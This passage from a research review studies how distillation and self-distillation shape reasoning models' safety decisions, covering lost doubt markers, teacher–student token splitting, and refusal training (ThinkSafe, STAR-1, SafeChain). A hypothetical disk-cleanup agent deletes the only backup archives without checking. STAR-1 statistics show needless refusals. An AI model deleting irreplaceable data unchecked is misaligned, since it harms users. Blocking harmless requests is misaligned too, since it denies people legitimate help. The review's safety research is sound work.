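| Link to the next step (style) | "Wait, before I do this," | Student: "Okay, so next," |
| Next step (capability) | Opens the note | Teacher: deletes the archives |
| Final message | "These are the only backup. Should I move them?" | Student: "I freed 40 GB." |

In the shared version it is the teacher that writes the delete command, because it is continuing from the student's words. It might also have opened the note anyway. Let $a$ be the probability that the teacher checks after a phrase of doubt and $b$ the probability that it checks after a neutral phrase. If the teacher would write a phrase of doubt with probability $h_T$ and the student with probability $h_S$, sharing the work lowers the chance of a check by

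$$(h_T-h_S)(a-b)$$

With invented values of $h_T = 0.9$, $h_S = 0.1$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.5$, the chance falls from about 90% to 54%. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, the phrase is just style and the split doesn't lower the chance.

Some evidence bears on that difference, all of it from harmful requests. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, found that passages where a model questions the request, often starting with "Wait, let me think again", were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones. These passages were also the most likely to come right before a turn to safety. That is a correlation. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) inserted phrases themselves and found that "Wait, think safely" steered models away from harmful reasoning but "Wait,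 think again" did not.

So a bare "wait" may be safe to leave to the student, although Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such words contribute to complex reasoning. "Before I do this" and "I should ask" are riskier because they point to an action, and TESSY's labelling instructions don't make clear how to classify them. A labeller could reasonably call "I should ask" either narration or a problem-solving step.

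He, Li and Chen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation*. They gave a teacher extra context, such as a reference solution to a mathematics problem, and recorded which words in a fixed text became more or less probable. The probability of "wait" and "check" shifted noticeably in about 90% of their appearances, compared with under 10% for digits. They class such words as surface form, and their training method discards the part of the teacher–student gap that these shifts can explain. Their argument for this is good in mathematics, where the probabilities still moved in the same direction 89% of the time when a wrong reference answer replaced the correct one. But an agent that has just read that the archives are the only backup should assign "wait" a higher probability than before, because it now has a reason to pause.

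Even if the teacher opens the note, the student could still lose the decision. The student usually decides when the thinking ends, and it tends to end it early. TESSY's responses were about 7,600 tokens shorter on average than GPT-OSS's, and also shorter than the student's own. Shorter responses save money on programming questions, but here the thinking could end before the check. The student also writes the final message, which determines whether the agent asks. With the warning already in the text, it may well ask, but it could also produce the softened question from the earlier example.

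### Splitting by disagreement instead

A developer could avoid labelling style by splitting the writing between teacher and student. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the student with a source document in its prompt. The student writes by default, and the teacher takes over for any token where the two models' predictions differ by more than a set threshold. Training covers every token, whichever model wrote it.

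They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. In the earlier KL example, where the student favours "delete" and the teacher favours "ask", it is about 0.23. With any threshold below that, the teacher would choose the token. The teacher would also choose many ordinary words unnecessarily, since most of the high-divergence tokens in *EOPSA* had nothing to do with safety. This makes the text less familiar to the student, but the teacher still makes the safety decision.

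On three question-answering tasks, the method scored within about 1.4 points of fully on-policy training or slightly above it, and used 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. In a separate test of forgetting, general ability fell by 1.4 points, compared with 4.5 for on-policy training. Talaei and colleagues were teaching facts and chemistry, so it is unknown whether a threshold that suits those tasks would also catch safety decisions.

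### Counting who wrote the decision

A small test would show which model writes the words that settle a decision in TESSY. A developer could collect 100 demonstrations in which the teacher checks, asks, refuses or stops, half of them for requests that the untrained student handles badly. TESSY would produce a version of each written jointly by the teacher and student, with a record of which model wrote each token. Huang and colleagues already print one such example with the student's words in colour. Two people who can't see which model wrote each token would mark the tokens that settle the decision, and the developer would count how many came from the student.

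The student writes about 22% of all tokens, which is the baseline for judging its share of decision tokens. If it had written 300 of 500 decision tokens (60%), the classifiers would clearly be treating decisions as style. The thinking and the final answer need separate counts because the student writes the whole final answer by design.

Counting tokens in the shared text misses any decision that has disappeared from it. In the table above, the teacher wrote the delete command, so the count would look reassuring even though the check is gone. The two people should also mark the teacher's solo runs and note which decisions have no counterpart in the shared version. To measure $a-b$ directly for each missing decision, the developer could go back to the student's last phrase before the runs diverged, replace it with the teacher's phrase, and let the teacher continue several times from each version.

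If the student turned out to be writing too many decisions, the labelling instructions would be the easiest thing to change. They could count any phrase that checks, expresses doubt or asks a question as capability. Retraining the classifiers would take little labelling, since TESSY still improved the student when its classifiers had learned from only 500 labelled excerpts. Changing who writes the final answers would be harder, because the programming gains disappeared when the teacher wrote all of them. Nobody has tested whether the gains would also disappear if the teacher wrote only the answers that ask a question or refuse.

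## When a rewritten answer loses its doubts

A demonstration can lose its doubts in rewriting even if nobody has classed them as style. A model that is given the answer has little need for false starts and checks, so it leaves out ones that a model without the answer would need. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much disappears and what happens to students trained on the result. They used competition mathematics problems, so applying their findings to safety decisions is an inference.

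### How much doubt survives

Kim and colleagues chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had solved on one to four of eight attempts. The model then answered each problem under four conditions: with no added text, with an earlier correct response that included its thinking, with the same response but no thinking, and with a new answer the model had written after reading the full response.

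To rank these conditions, they use the information that the extra text $c$ gives about an ideal response $y^*$ to the problem $x$:

$$I(y^*;c\mid x)=H(y^*\mid x)-H(y^*\mid x,c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The quantity is zero when the model sees only the problem and largest when it sees the full response. Removing the thinking or regenerating the answer can only lose information. The mathematics doesn't determine which loses more, but Kim and colleagues rank the regenerated answer as more informative, and the model scored higher with it.

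They counted ten markers of uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "check". The last column of the table is the average count divided by the average length.

| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens | Markers | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Earlier response, thinking removed | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
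| Answer regenerated from the full response | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full earlier response | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The guided answers were much shorter, but even per 1,000 tokens they contained only a third as many markers of doubt. The response the model was reading probably expressed many doubts, since a model of this kind normally writes that way, and the model left nearly all of them out.

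The doubts disappeared when the model was given complete reasoning leading to the answer as well as the answer itself. With the thinking removed, it still had a write-up of about 640 tokens that ended in the answer, but it expressed doubt almost as often as it did without help. A model rewriting a teacher's demonstration is usually given the complete reasoning too.

One of the problems asks how many ways eight rooks can stand on squares of the same colour on a 9×9 board, with none attacking another. Both the unguided and the guided answer reach 40,320. In the unguided answer, the model considers and drops several methods before it notices that the squares of one colour split into two independent groups. The guided answer states the split without showing that search, so a student could learn from it what the split is but not how to look for one.

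### Training on the surer answers

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of each kind. The unguided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. The table shows accuracy on four mathematics tests, the hardest of which are the two AIME competitions.

| Training data | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
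| Unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Guided responses | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The model being trained wrote every training response, and all of them were correct. A filter that checked final answers would have passed both sets, yet training on the guided set cut the model's accuracy on AIME24 by more than half.

The two sets differ in length as well as in doubt, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A companion paper, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, at least hides the answers from the models. They solved problems unaided, under an instruction not to express doubt, and then trained on 800 of their own correct solutions. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 30%, and a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 43.3%. AIME24 has only 30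 problems, but the larger model's drop amounts to eleven problems.

The companion paper also suggests why doubt might help. When a base model goes wrong in mathematics, its steps often stay consistent with one another, so nothing prompts it to recheck them. The researchers cut off failed solutions partway through and inserted a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?", which didn't identify any error. About 15% of the failed solutions then reached the right answer. Some would have done so if restarted without the phrase, but near the end of a solution, almost none did.

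Most expressions of doubt are unnecessary. In four reasoning models, only about a quarter of the corrections that began with unprompted doubt came in solutions that were wrong. Most checks before deleting files are probably unnecessary too, because most old archives are disposable. A rewriter that keeps only the steps that changed the outcome would remove most of those checks, leaving the student few examples of checking.

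### When the informed copy grades the student

The loss also occurs when an informed copy of the student writes nothing and only grades the student's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues also used this approach, called on-policy self-distillation. Kim and colleagues compared one such method, SDPO, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers and shows the model no solution.

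With the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO raised AIME24 accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with the full solution lowered it by about 40% of its original value. Removing the thinking from the solution reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode lost 12% of its accuracy, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version lost 46%. Accuracy fell further when the copy's weights also changed during training. Kim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the teacher becomes more confident as the student does.

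One of the worked examples asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. The GRPO model correctly answered 45. The SDPO model worked out that the digits in each column must add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8. It then ignored the top-row condition, let each column vary freely, and answered 1,000. It checked its work against the sample grid in the question, which satisfies both conditions and so couldn't reveal the mistake. Trying a top row of three zeros would have revealed it, because those digits don't add up to 8.

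Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, independently found the same kind of damage. All five of their thinking models got worse, losing up to 17% of their original accuracy. A 1.7-billion-parameter student that scored 37.2% before training rose to 39.2% with a larger teacher that was given only the problem. It fell to 35.0% when that teacher was also given a worked solution, and to 30.8% when the teacher was a copy of the student given a worked solution. At points where the student had begun to reconsider, the teacher without the solution encouraged the words the student used, while the teacher with the solution discouraged them.

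### Is the missing doubt the cause?

Kim and colleagues tested this by penalising the marker words directly during GRPO, with no solution involved. GRPO gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which makes the token more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. For the ten markers, they replaced it with

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

so training discouraged these words even in correct solutions. The answers became shorter and less accurate, as they had with SDPO, but the loss was smaller. Kim and colleagues suggest that a list of ten words misses many ways of expressing doubt. They call the result causal evidence that suppressing doubt contributes to the decline. The smaller loss also leaves room for other causes, and a penalty on such common words might disrupt reasoning in ways unrelated to doubt. Penalising equally common neutral words would help to separate these effects.

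*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) complicates this explanation. After self-distillation, its Qwen3-4B model's average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 52.5%, but the model used hesitation words at almost the same rate (13.9 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 13.7 before). The share of its responses that referred to a solution it had never been given rose from 13.6% to 66.7%. Kaur and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer markers of doubt after adjusting for length.

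An informed teacher can therefore do harm in at least two ways, by discouraging checks and by teaching the student to rely on information it doesn't have. Chen and colleagues countered both by steering the teacher's internal activity away from citing the solution and towards reconsidering as it graded. Accuracy rose to 61.1%, and references to an unseen solution fell to 13.1%.

### Where shorter reasoning helps

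On chemistry questions, SDPO made answers much shorter and raised accuracy above GRPO's. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to task coverage, the range of problems a model has to handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. Their mathematics set has about 14,000 varied problems, and the tests include kinds of problems that weren't in the training set.

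Chemistry and mathematics differ in many other ways, so the researchers also varied the number of training problems within mathematics, using Qwen3-8B with thinking switched off. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On separate tests, the students trained on the fewest problems did worst despite their high training scores, and even with the full training set, SDPO scored below the untrained model.

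Some expressed doubt is also unnecessary. GRPO made Qwen3-8B express less doubt in thinking mode, while its accuracy stayed roughly stable. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distilled models matched or beat the originals when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, because their shorter reasoning fit within the limit. The self-distilled models fell behind when the limit allowed longer reasoning.

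Self-distillation with full solutions can even improve mathematics performance when the student trains with thinking mode off. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired such a student with a thinking teacher and gained about 3 to 8 points over the untrained models, though these figures are inflated because they use the best checkpoint for each test. The solution may not explain the gain, which seems to come mostly from the teacher's thinking mode. In a similar setup, Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that teachers given only the problem often did as well as those given the solution, or better.

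### Why an informed rewriter might not look

In the disk-space run, the agent opens the note because it doesn't know what the archives are. Suppose the student thinks there is a 10% chance that a folder like this holds the only backup. Its uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, and reading the note removes all of it. If $Z$ is whether the archives are the only backup, $o$ is the text of the note and $c$ is the teacher's finished run, then

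$$I(Z;o\mid x)\approx 0.47, \qquad I(Z;o\mid x,c)=0$$

The rewriter has already seen the note's contents in the teacher's run, so it might skip opening the note and go straight to "These archives are the only backup. Should I move them?" This rewrite keeps the final decision and the reason but removes the step that produced them. A student trained on it might learn to say that files are backups without looking, much as the student in Chen and colleagues' study cited solutions it had never seen.

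The problem is worse across a whole dataset. Suppose a developer has 100 such demonstrations, and the archives are disposable in 90 and the only backup in 10. An informed rewriter could delete immediately in the 90 and ask immediately in the 10, and be right every time. But the student can't tell the two groups apart from the requests, so minimising its loss teaches it to delete with a probability of 0.9 without checking. On new requests with the same mix, it would destroy about nine of every ten irreplaceable backups.

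Robotics researchers call this an imitation gap, according to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation. When an expert acts on information the learner can't see, a learner that copies the expert learns only the expert's average behaviour. If the demonstrations had included opening the note, the student would have had the information it needed to choose.

The closest evidence from agents comes from web search, where the loss of doubt affected the student's actions as well as its words. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 50 questions that normally took it 17.7 steps, and it answered 46% correctly. When it was given key pieces of evidence in advance, it took 3.5 steps and its accuracy rose to 82%. When it was given the answer as well, it took 2.4 steps and reached 96%. Despite this teacher's higher accuracy, a student trained directly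 to match the agent that had the evidence searched less than one trained with GRPO (30.9 turns compared with 36.1) and scored slightly lower (11.8% compared with 12.8%).

A model given hints may also skip the task. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) found that on a customer-service benchmark, such a model could take the answer from the hints without performing the actions that would have updated the database.

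Agents have an advantage over models that solve mathematics problems without tools. Kim and colleagues point out in the companion paper that a tool result can expose a mistake even when the agent has expressed no doubt, so agents may depend less on saying "wait". In the disk-space run, though, the agent still has to decide to open the note.

### Showing the rewriter less

The obvious remedy is to give the rewriter less information. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, removing the thinking from the reference restored most of the doubt. Kaur and colleagues found less damage when the teacher saw only the final answer. Tian and colleagues tested short hints, such as the name of a method or a general way to frame the problem. The best of these beat full solutions by 1.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter student and 1.6 points for an 8-billion-parameter one, but the smallest student did best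 with the full solution.

Asking for more doubt works less well. When Kim and colleagues told the informed model to solve the problem from scratch and express as much uncertainty as it could, the average number of markers rose from 8.8 to only 31.4, and students trained this way still lost much of their accuracy. SDFT's rewriting prompt presents the reference as a guide and has no instruction to express doubt.

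For safety demonstrations, the kind of information the rewriter gets may matter more than the amount. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation worked when the extra information was a rule shared across inputs, such as a system prompt, and failed when it was specific to one input, such as the answer to a problem. A student can follow the rule "look for a backup before deleting anything" in any folder, while "these archives are the only backup" is a fact about one folder. A developer could give the rewriter the rule and let it discover the fact by opening the note. If the rewriter has to work from the teacher's run, the developer could reveal the run one step at a time, so that the rewriter never knows more than the agent knew at that point. No published work has tested either approach on safety decisions.

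Withholding information has drawbacks. Zou and colleagues found that agents without a thinking mode usually learned more from full trajectories than from short hints, and that including the tools' output often helped further. They measured task completion, which wouldn't show whether an agent had become less careful. A rewriter given less information also makes more mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, removing the thinking raised the share of wrong answers from 2% to 22%.

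Giving a model the solution may not make it good at catching such mistakes. Qiu and Agarwal gave models the worked solution and asked whether a partial answer was correct so far. The models identified only 13% to 25.5% of the partial answers that contained an error, and the two larger models identified fewer with the solution than without it.

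## Letting the student write its own refusals

A rewriter that has read the teacher's whole answer tends to leave out the doubts and checks that led to it. A developer can avoid this by telling the student only which decision to reach, without showing it an answer. ThinkSafe (Lee et al., January 2026) does this for refusals. It made most of the models tested much less likely to answer harmful requests, usually with little loss of reasoning ability. But it only works if the student can write a good refusal when told to, and if the developer already knows which requests call for one.

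### Safety data from other models

ThinkSafe is an alternative to training on safe answers written by other models. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, built such a dataset for reasoning models. They had a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer each of 50,000 prompts five times. They kept a prompt only if the safety guard Llama-Guard approved all five answers, then picked one at random. This left about 40,000 examples.

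Training a 7-billion-parameter R1 student on SafeChain raised its share of safe responses on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 36.4% to 53.4%, and its coding score held steady. Training it instead on GPT-3.5 answers to the same prompts, which were safe but contained no long reasoning, raised the share to 95.2% but cut its score on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench from 39.3% to 14.5%.

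Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples in *STAR-1*. They gave DeepSeek-R1 about 41,000 harmful requests, each with a written policy for its category of harm, and had it reason from the policy to an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning. The researchers kept a varied 1,000 of the 2,368 that got full marks on all three. Training all the weights of the same 7-billion-parameter student on this set raised its average on four safety benchmarks from 45.4% to 93.3% and lowered its reasoning average from 60.4% to 57.4%.

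STAR-1 also made students refuse too often. Two of them refused about 31% of harmless requests that only looked dangerous. Adding 915 harmless examples of this type to the training data lowered this rate to about 22%, but the average safety rate fell by 3.7 points.

Training on a safe teacher's responses can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, published in late 2025, trained three students on o1-mini's responses to harmful prompts in ten languages. On a separate multilingual test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of requests. The table gives the students' percentages on the same test.

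| Student | Before training | After all of o1-mini's responses | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

When the researchers repeated the run with other random seeds, Llama's increase was within the noise, but the other two were not. Part of Qwen's increase may reflect better fluency. In Swahili, 87% of its original answers were incoherent or irrelevant, so the judge counted them as invalid instead of unsafe. After training, more of its Swahili answers made sense, and more were unsafe.

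The last column, which leaves out the "boundary" responses, suggests that unclear decisions caused much of the decline in safety. The plain refusals came from the same teacher, yet they made two of the three students safer than before training. School mathematics scores fell by roughly 4 to 9 points with or without the boundary responses. No student trained on its own refusals, so the study can't show whether the teacher's wording caused the drop in mathematics scores.

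### How ThinkSafe works

ThinkSafe takes its prompts from SafeChain but discards the answers. A frozen copy of the student writes new ones:

1. For a harmful prompt, the developer puts an instruction in front: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The student writes its reasoning and a response.
2. For a harmless prompt, the student answers as usual, with no added instruction.
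3. Llama-Guard reads every response, and the developer drops those it labels unsafe.
4. The student trains on the remaining pairs with the ordinary SFT loss. The refusal instruction is no longer in the prompt, so the student learns to refuse without it.

The harmless examples are there to stop the student from refusing everything. The method takes little compute because the student writes the data only once. For the smallest Qwen3 model, writing the data and training on it took about three hours, a seventh of the time reinforcement learning took.

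The guard rejected few responses to harmful prompts, only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's and 4.84% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. It rejected more from the smallest R1 student, at 12.86%.

Lee and colleagues also tried other instructions on the smallest Qwen3 model. Putting the instruction after the request rather than before made little difference. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing produced less safe students. The researchers suggest that the extra steps weaken the instruction.

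### Why the student's own safe answers are the closest

The theoretical argument for ThinkSafe is about KL divergence. Let $p$ be the untrained student's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $\alpha$ the probability that the guard accepts an answer drawn from it. Removing the unsafe answers and rescaling the rest to sum to one gives a new distribution, $p^+$. For any distribution $r$ made up only of accepted answers,

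$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the distance added by giving up the unsafe answers, and it is the same for every $r$. The second is zero only when $r=p^+$. The safe target closest to the student is therefore the student's own answers with the unsafe ones removed. Any other source, whether another model or the same student under an instruction, adds to the distance.

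Suppose that, on the disk-space request, the student deletes the archives 80% of the time. It asks a routine "Are you sure?" without opening the note 15% of the time, and opens the note and explains the danger 5% of the time. A guard accepts the last two responses, so $\alpha=0.2$.

| Source of the accepted answers | Routine question | Opens the note | Divergence from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
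| Student | 75% | 25% | 1.61 |
| Student told to be careful | 60% | 40% | 1.66 |
| Careful teacher | 25% | 75% | 2.16 |

The teacher's extra 0.55 comes entirely from opening the note more often, which is what the student most needs to learn. Under the theory, all accepted answers are equally good, and training should favor those the student already gives, as GRAPE does when it ranks answers by likelihood.

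Lee and colleagues then compare ThinkSafe with a teacher across a whole dataset. If $\lambda$ is the share of harmful prompts, the teacher's target is further from the student than ThinkSafe's by

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b + \lambda\,(G_h - H)$$

Here $G_b$ and $G_h$ are the teacher's average excess divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ is the excess that the refusal instruction adds. ThinkSafe has no excess on harmless prompts because the student answers those without an instruction. The paper also shows that $H$ can't exceed the average of $\log(1+V)$, where $V$ measures how unevenly the instruction changes the odds of the accepted answers. In the disk-space example $V$ is 0.12, so the limit is 0.11; the actual excess is 0.05. An instruction that made every accepted answer twice as likely would have a $V$ of zero and add no excess.

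The comparison depends on quantities that nobody has measured for these models. The low perplexity of ThinkSafe's refusals fits the theory but doesn't measure divergence directly. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a closer target doesn't guarantee a better student.

The theory implies that filtering answers to harmless prompts can change their average score by no more than the share the guard rejects, as long as each score is between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one). The guard rejected 0.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers, so the filtered answers could be at most about 0.7 percentage points less accurate than the student's usual ones. Training on them may still introduce other errors.

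### Which prompts survive the filter

When Lee and colleagues left out the instruction and applied SafeChain's rule instead, Qwen3-8B became slightly less safe. The table compares that rule with two looser ones, assuming the answers are independent.

| Rule | Student safe 90% of the time | Safe 50% of the time | Safe 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if all five answers are safe | 59% | 3% | 0.03% |
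| Keep if a single answer is safe | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Keep if any of five answers is safe | Over 99.9% | 97% | 67% |

Suppose a developer starts with 500 prompts that the student handles safely 90% of the time and 500 that it handles safely 20% of the time. SafeChain's rule would keep about 295 of the first group and probably none of the second. The resulting data would look safe to a reader but would contain almost no examples of the student correcting a bad habit.

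This makes the unsteered version a weak baseline for ThinkSafe. Keeping one safe answer out of five for each prompt would preserve most of the difficult prompts without any instruction, but would still lose those the student almost never answers safely. Lee and colleagues did not report testing this rule.

ThinkSafe also uses prompts that SafeChain had already filtered, removing any on which the 70-billion-parameter model gave an unsafe response at least once in five attempts. This may be one reason the guard rejected so little.

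A narrower rule for refusing left many more prompts without a usable refusal. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used ThinkSafe's recipe to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. With one attempt per prompt, the student failed on 19.88% of about 40,000 harmful prompts. Their check was stricter, since it required a refusal and not just a safe response, but the student was also less likely to refuse such requests. Retrying the failed prompts with increasingly forceful instructions cut the failure rate to 0.20%.

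### Safety and reasoning after training

Lee and colleagues trained seven models and compared ThinkSafe with five other methods. Each cell below gives the safety score, then the reasoning score. The safety score covers three benchmarks of harmful requests and XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous; lower is better. The reasoning score is average accuracy on four math and science tests, so higher is better.

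| Student | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

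On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks of harmful requests, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses fell from 38.2% to 9.6%. Larger models improved too. Qwen3-32B's safety score, where lower is better, fell from 19.7 to 5.6 with no loss of reasoning ability.

The gains in reasoning are harder to credit to ThinkSafe, because every method in the comparison raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score by about two points or more, including one that trained it on refusals with almost no reasoning. Safety data is unlikely to have taught the model mathematics or science, so the training may only have changed how it presented its answers.

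Training on SafeChain made the two larger Qwen models in the table less safe. Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject rose from 8.3% to 41.2%, although a guard had approved every answer in the dataset. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the model that wrote those answers responded unsafely to roughly 40% to 45% of StrongReject requests. Qwen3-4B was therefore learning from a teacher much less safe than itself, which may partly explain the increase.

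STAR-1 produced a safer R1-Distill-8B than ThinkSafe (13.6 for STAR-1 and 19.1 for ThinkSafe, where lower is safer). Some of STAR-1's requests came from HarmBench, which may have helped on that benchmark, but its biggest lead was on StrongReject (3.5% harmful compared with 26.5%). STAR-1 also lowered the student's reasoning score by about three points and raised needless refusals to 12%, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe.

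STAR-1 also performed far better in its creators' tests than in Lee and colleagues'. Before training, R1-Distill-7B gave unsafe answers to about 64% of StrongReject requests in both studies. Wang and colleagues, who updated all the weights, lowered the rate to 1% by training on STAR-1. Lee and colleagues, who used LoRA on a small part of the model, lowered it to 48% with STAR-1 and 42% with ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe's lead on this student may apply only to light training, and they leave full fine-tuning to future work.

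Llama-Guard both filtered the training data and judged whether responses were harmful, so the students might have learned to pass that guard's checks in particular. When Lee and colleagues filtered with WildGuard instead, Qwen3-4B's safety score was almost the same, at 4.9. Llama-Guard still judged the final responses, and it agreed with human labels on 88.2% of reasoning models' answers in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

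### Trading refusals between models

Lee and colleagues swapped data between two students of similar size to separate the effect of self-writing from that of model size. Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote a dataset under the refusal instruction, then trained on the other's. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell 22.6 points after the swap, compared with only half a point when it trained on its own data. A larger pair showed the same pattern, so the difference in size between student and teacher doesn't fully explain the learnability gap. The datasets may have included answers to ordinary requests, which could account for much of the lost reasoning.

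For safety, however, the other model's data was sometimes better. R1-Distill-1.5B's safety score improved by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3-1.7B's data, but by only 8 points when it trained on its own. Qwen3-1.7B was the safer of the two before training, so its responses may have contained better decisions. A developer would then have to choose between Qwen's better decisions and wording more familiar to the R1 student. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the student could get both by rewriting Qwen's refusals.

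### Refusals without their reasons

ThinkSafe's refusals include the reasoning that led to them. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning but kept the refusals, R1-Distill-7B's safety score, where lower is safer, rose from 29.5 to 44.4, slightly worse than before any training. The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 19.1 to 33.7, and its reasoning score fell by more than three points. The smallest Qwen3 model instead became a little safer, although its reasoning still got worse.

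Wang and colleagues found something similar with STAR-1. When they removed the reasoning from the training data, the share of safe responses from their smallest R1 student fell from 90.3% to 54.1%. But chat models that answer without first writing out their reasoning did slightly better when trained on data without reasoning.

These results may mean that a reasoning model learns a refusal more reliably when it also learns the reasons for it, or that the model does badly when its training data includes reasoning before ordinary answers but not before refusals. Lee and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the lost reasoning ability, but note that their test can't confirm it. Pairing refusals with irrelevant reasoning of the same length would help to separate the two. Under either explanation, a rewriter that keeps only the final message of a reasoning model's refusal could preserve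 the decision in the data and still weaken what the student learns from it.

### Turning refusals into safe help

*SHARD*, published in June 2026, also has models write their own safety data, but aims to make them more helpful. Many models refuse any request that sounds dangerous, even when they could safely answer part of it. SHARD starts with such a request and the model's first response. The model rewrites the request to bring out a plausible legitimate need, then rewrites its response to meet that need. After the judge has filtered the results as described earlier, the model trains on the original requests paired with its rewritten responses.

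Training on the model's own words works well here too. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B's responses beat its original ones in 89.7% of comparisons and lost in 9.1%. When a much larger Qwen model wrote the improved responses instead, the figures were 83.4% and 16.3%. Phi-4 and both Qwen students showed a similar pattern. The judge compared each trained student with its untrained version, so these results don't directly compare the two kinds of data.

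The judge usually rated the new responses as safe as the old ones, and Llama-Guard labeled at least 91.5% of them safe. The added help was greatest on the requests the test set classed as most harmful, because the models had usually refused those outright. SHARD therefore changes some decisions from refusing to giving partial help. The guidelines for doing so come from outside the student. The researchers wrote the general ones with a philosophy professor, drawing on John Stuart Mill's principle that only harm to others justifies restricting someone, and GPT-5.4 adapted them to particular kinds of harm.

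Mistral-7B gained nothing from its own rewrites. Even before training, its rewritten responses to one set of requests lost to its originals 55.2% of the time and won 22.9%. The researchers suspect that the model was too weak to keep track of the request, the rewritten request and the first response at once. Training on the larger model's responses did help it, so an outside teacher is still useful when the student can't write a good example itself.

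### What the student has to know already

ThinkSafe assumes that a student can still recognise harm and refuse, even if it usually complies. Jiang and colleagues found strong evidence for this in R1 models. When they made R1-Distill-7B skip its reasoning, its share of safe responses on StrongReject rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training. The model could already refuse, but its long reasoning usually led it to comply.

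Other models may be less able to write their own refusals. Lee and colleagues expect ThinkSafe to fail on base models that have never had safety training. Fu and colleagues likewise report that their related method helped more when the instruction turned more of a model's answers into refusals.

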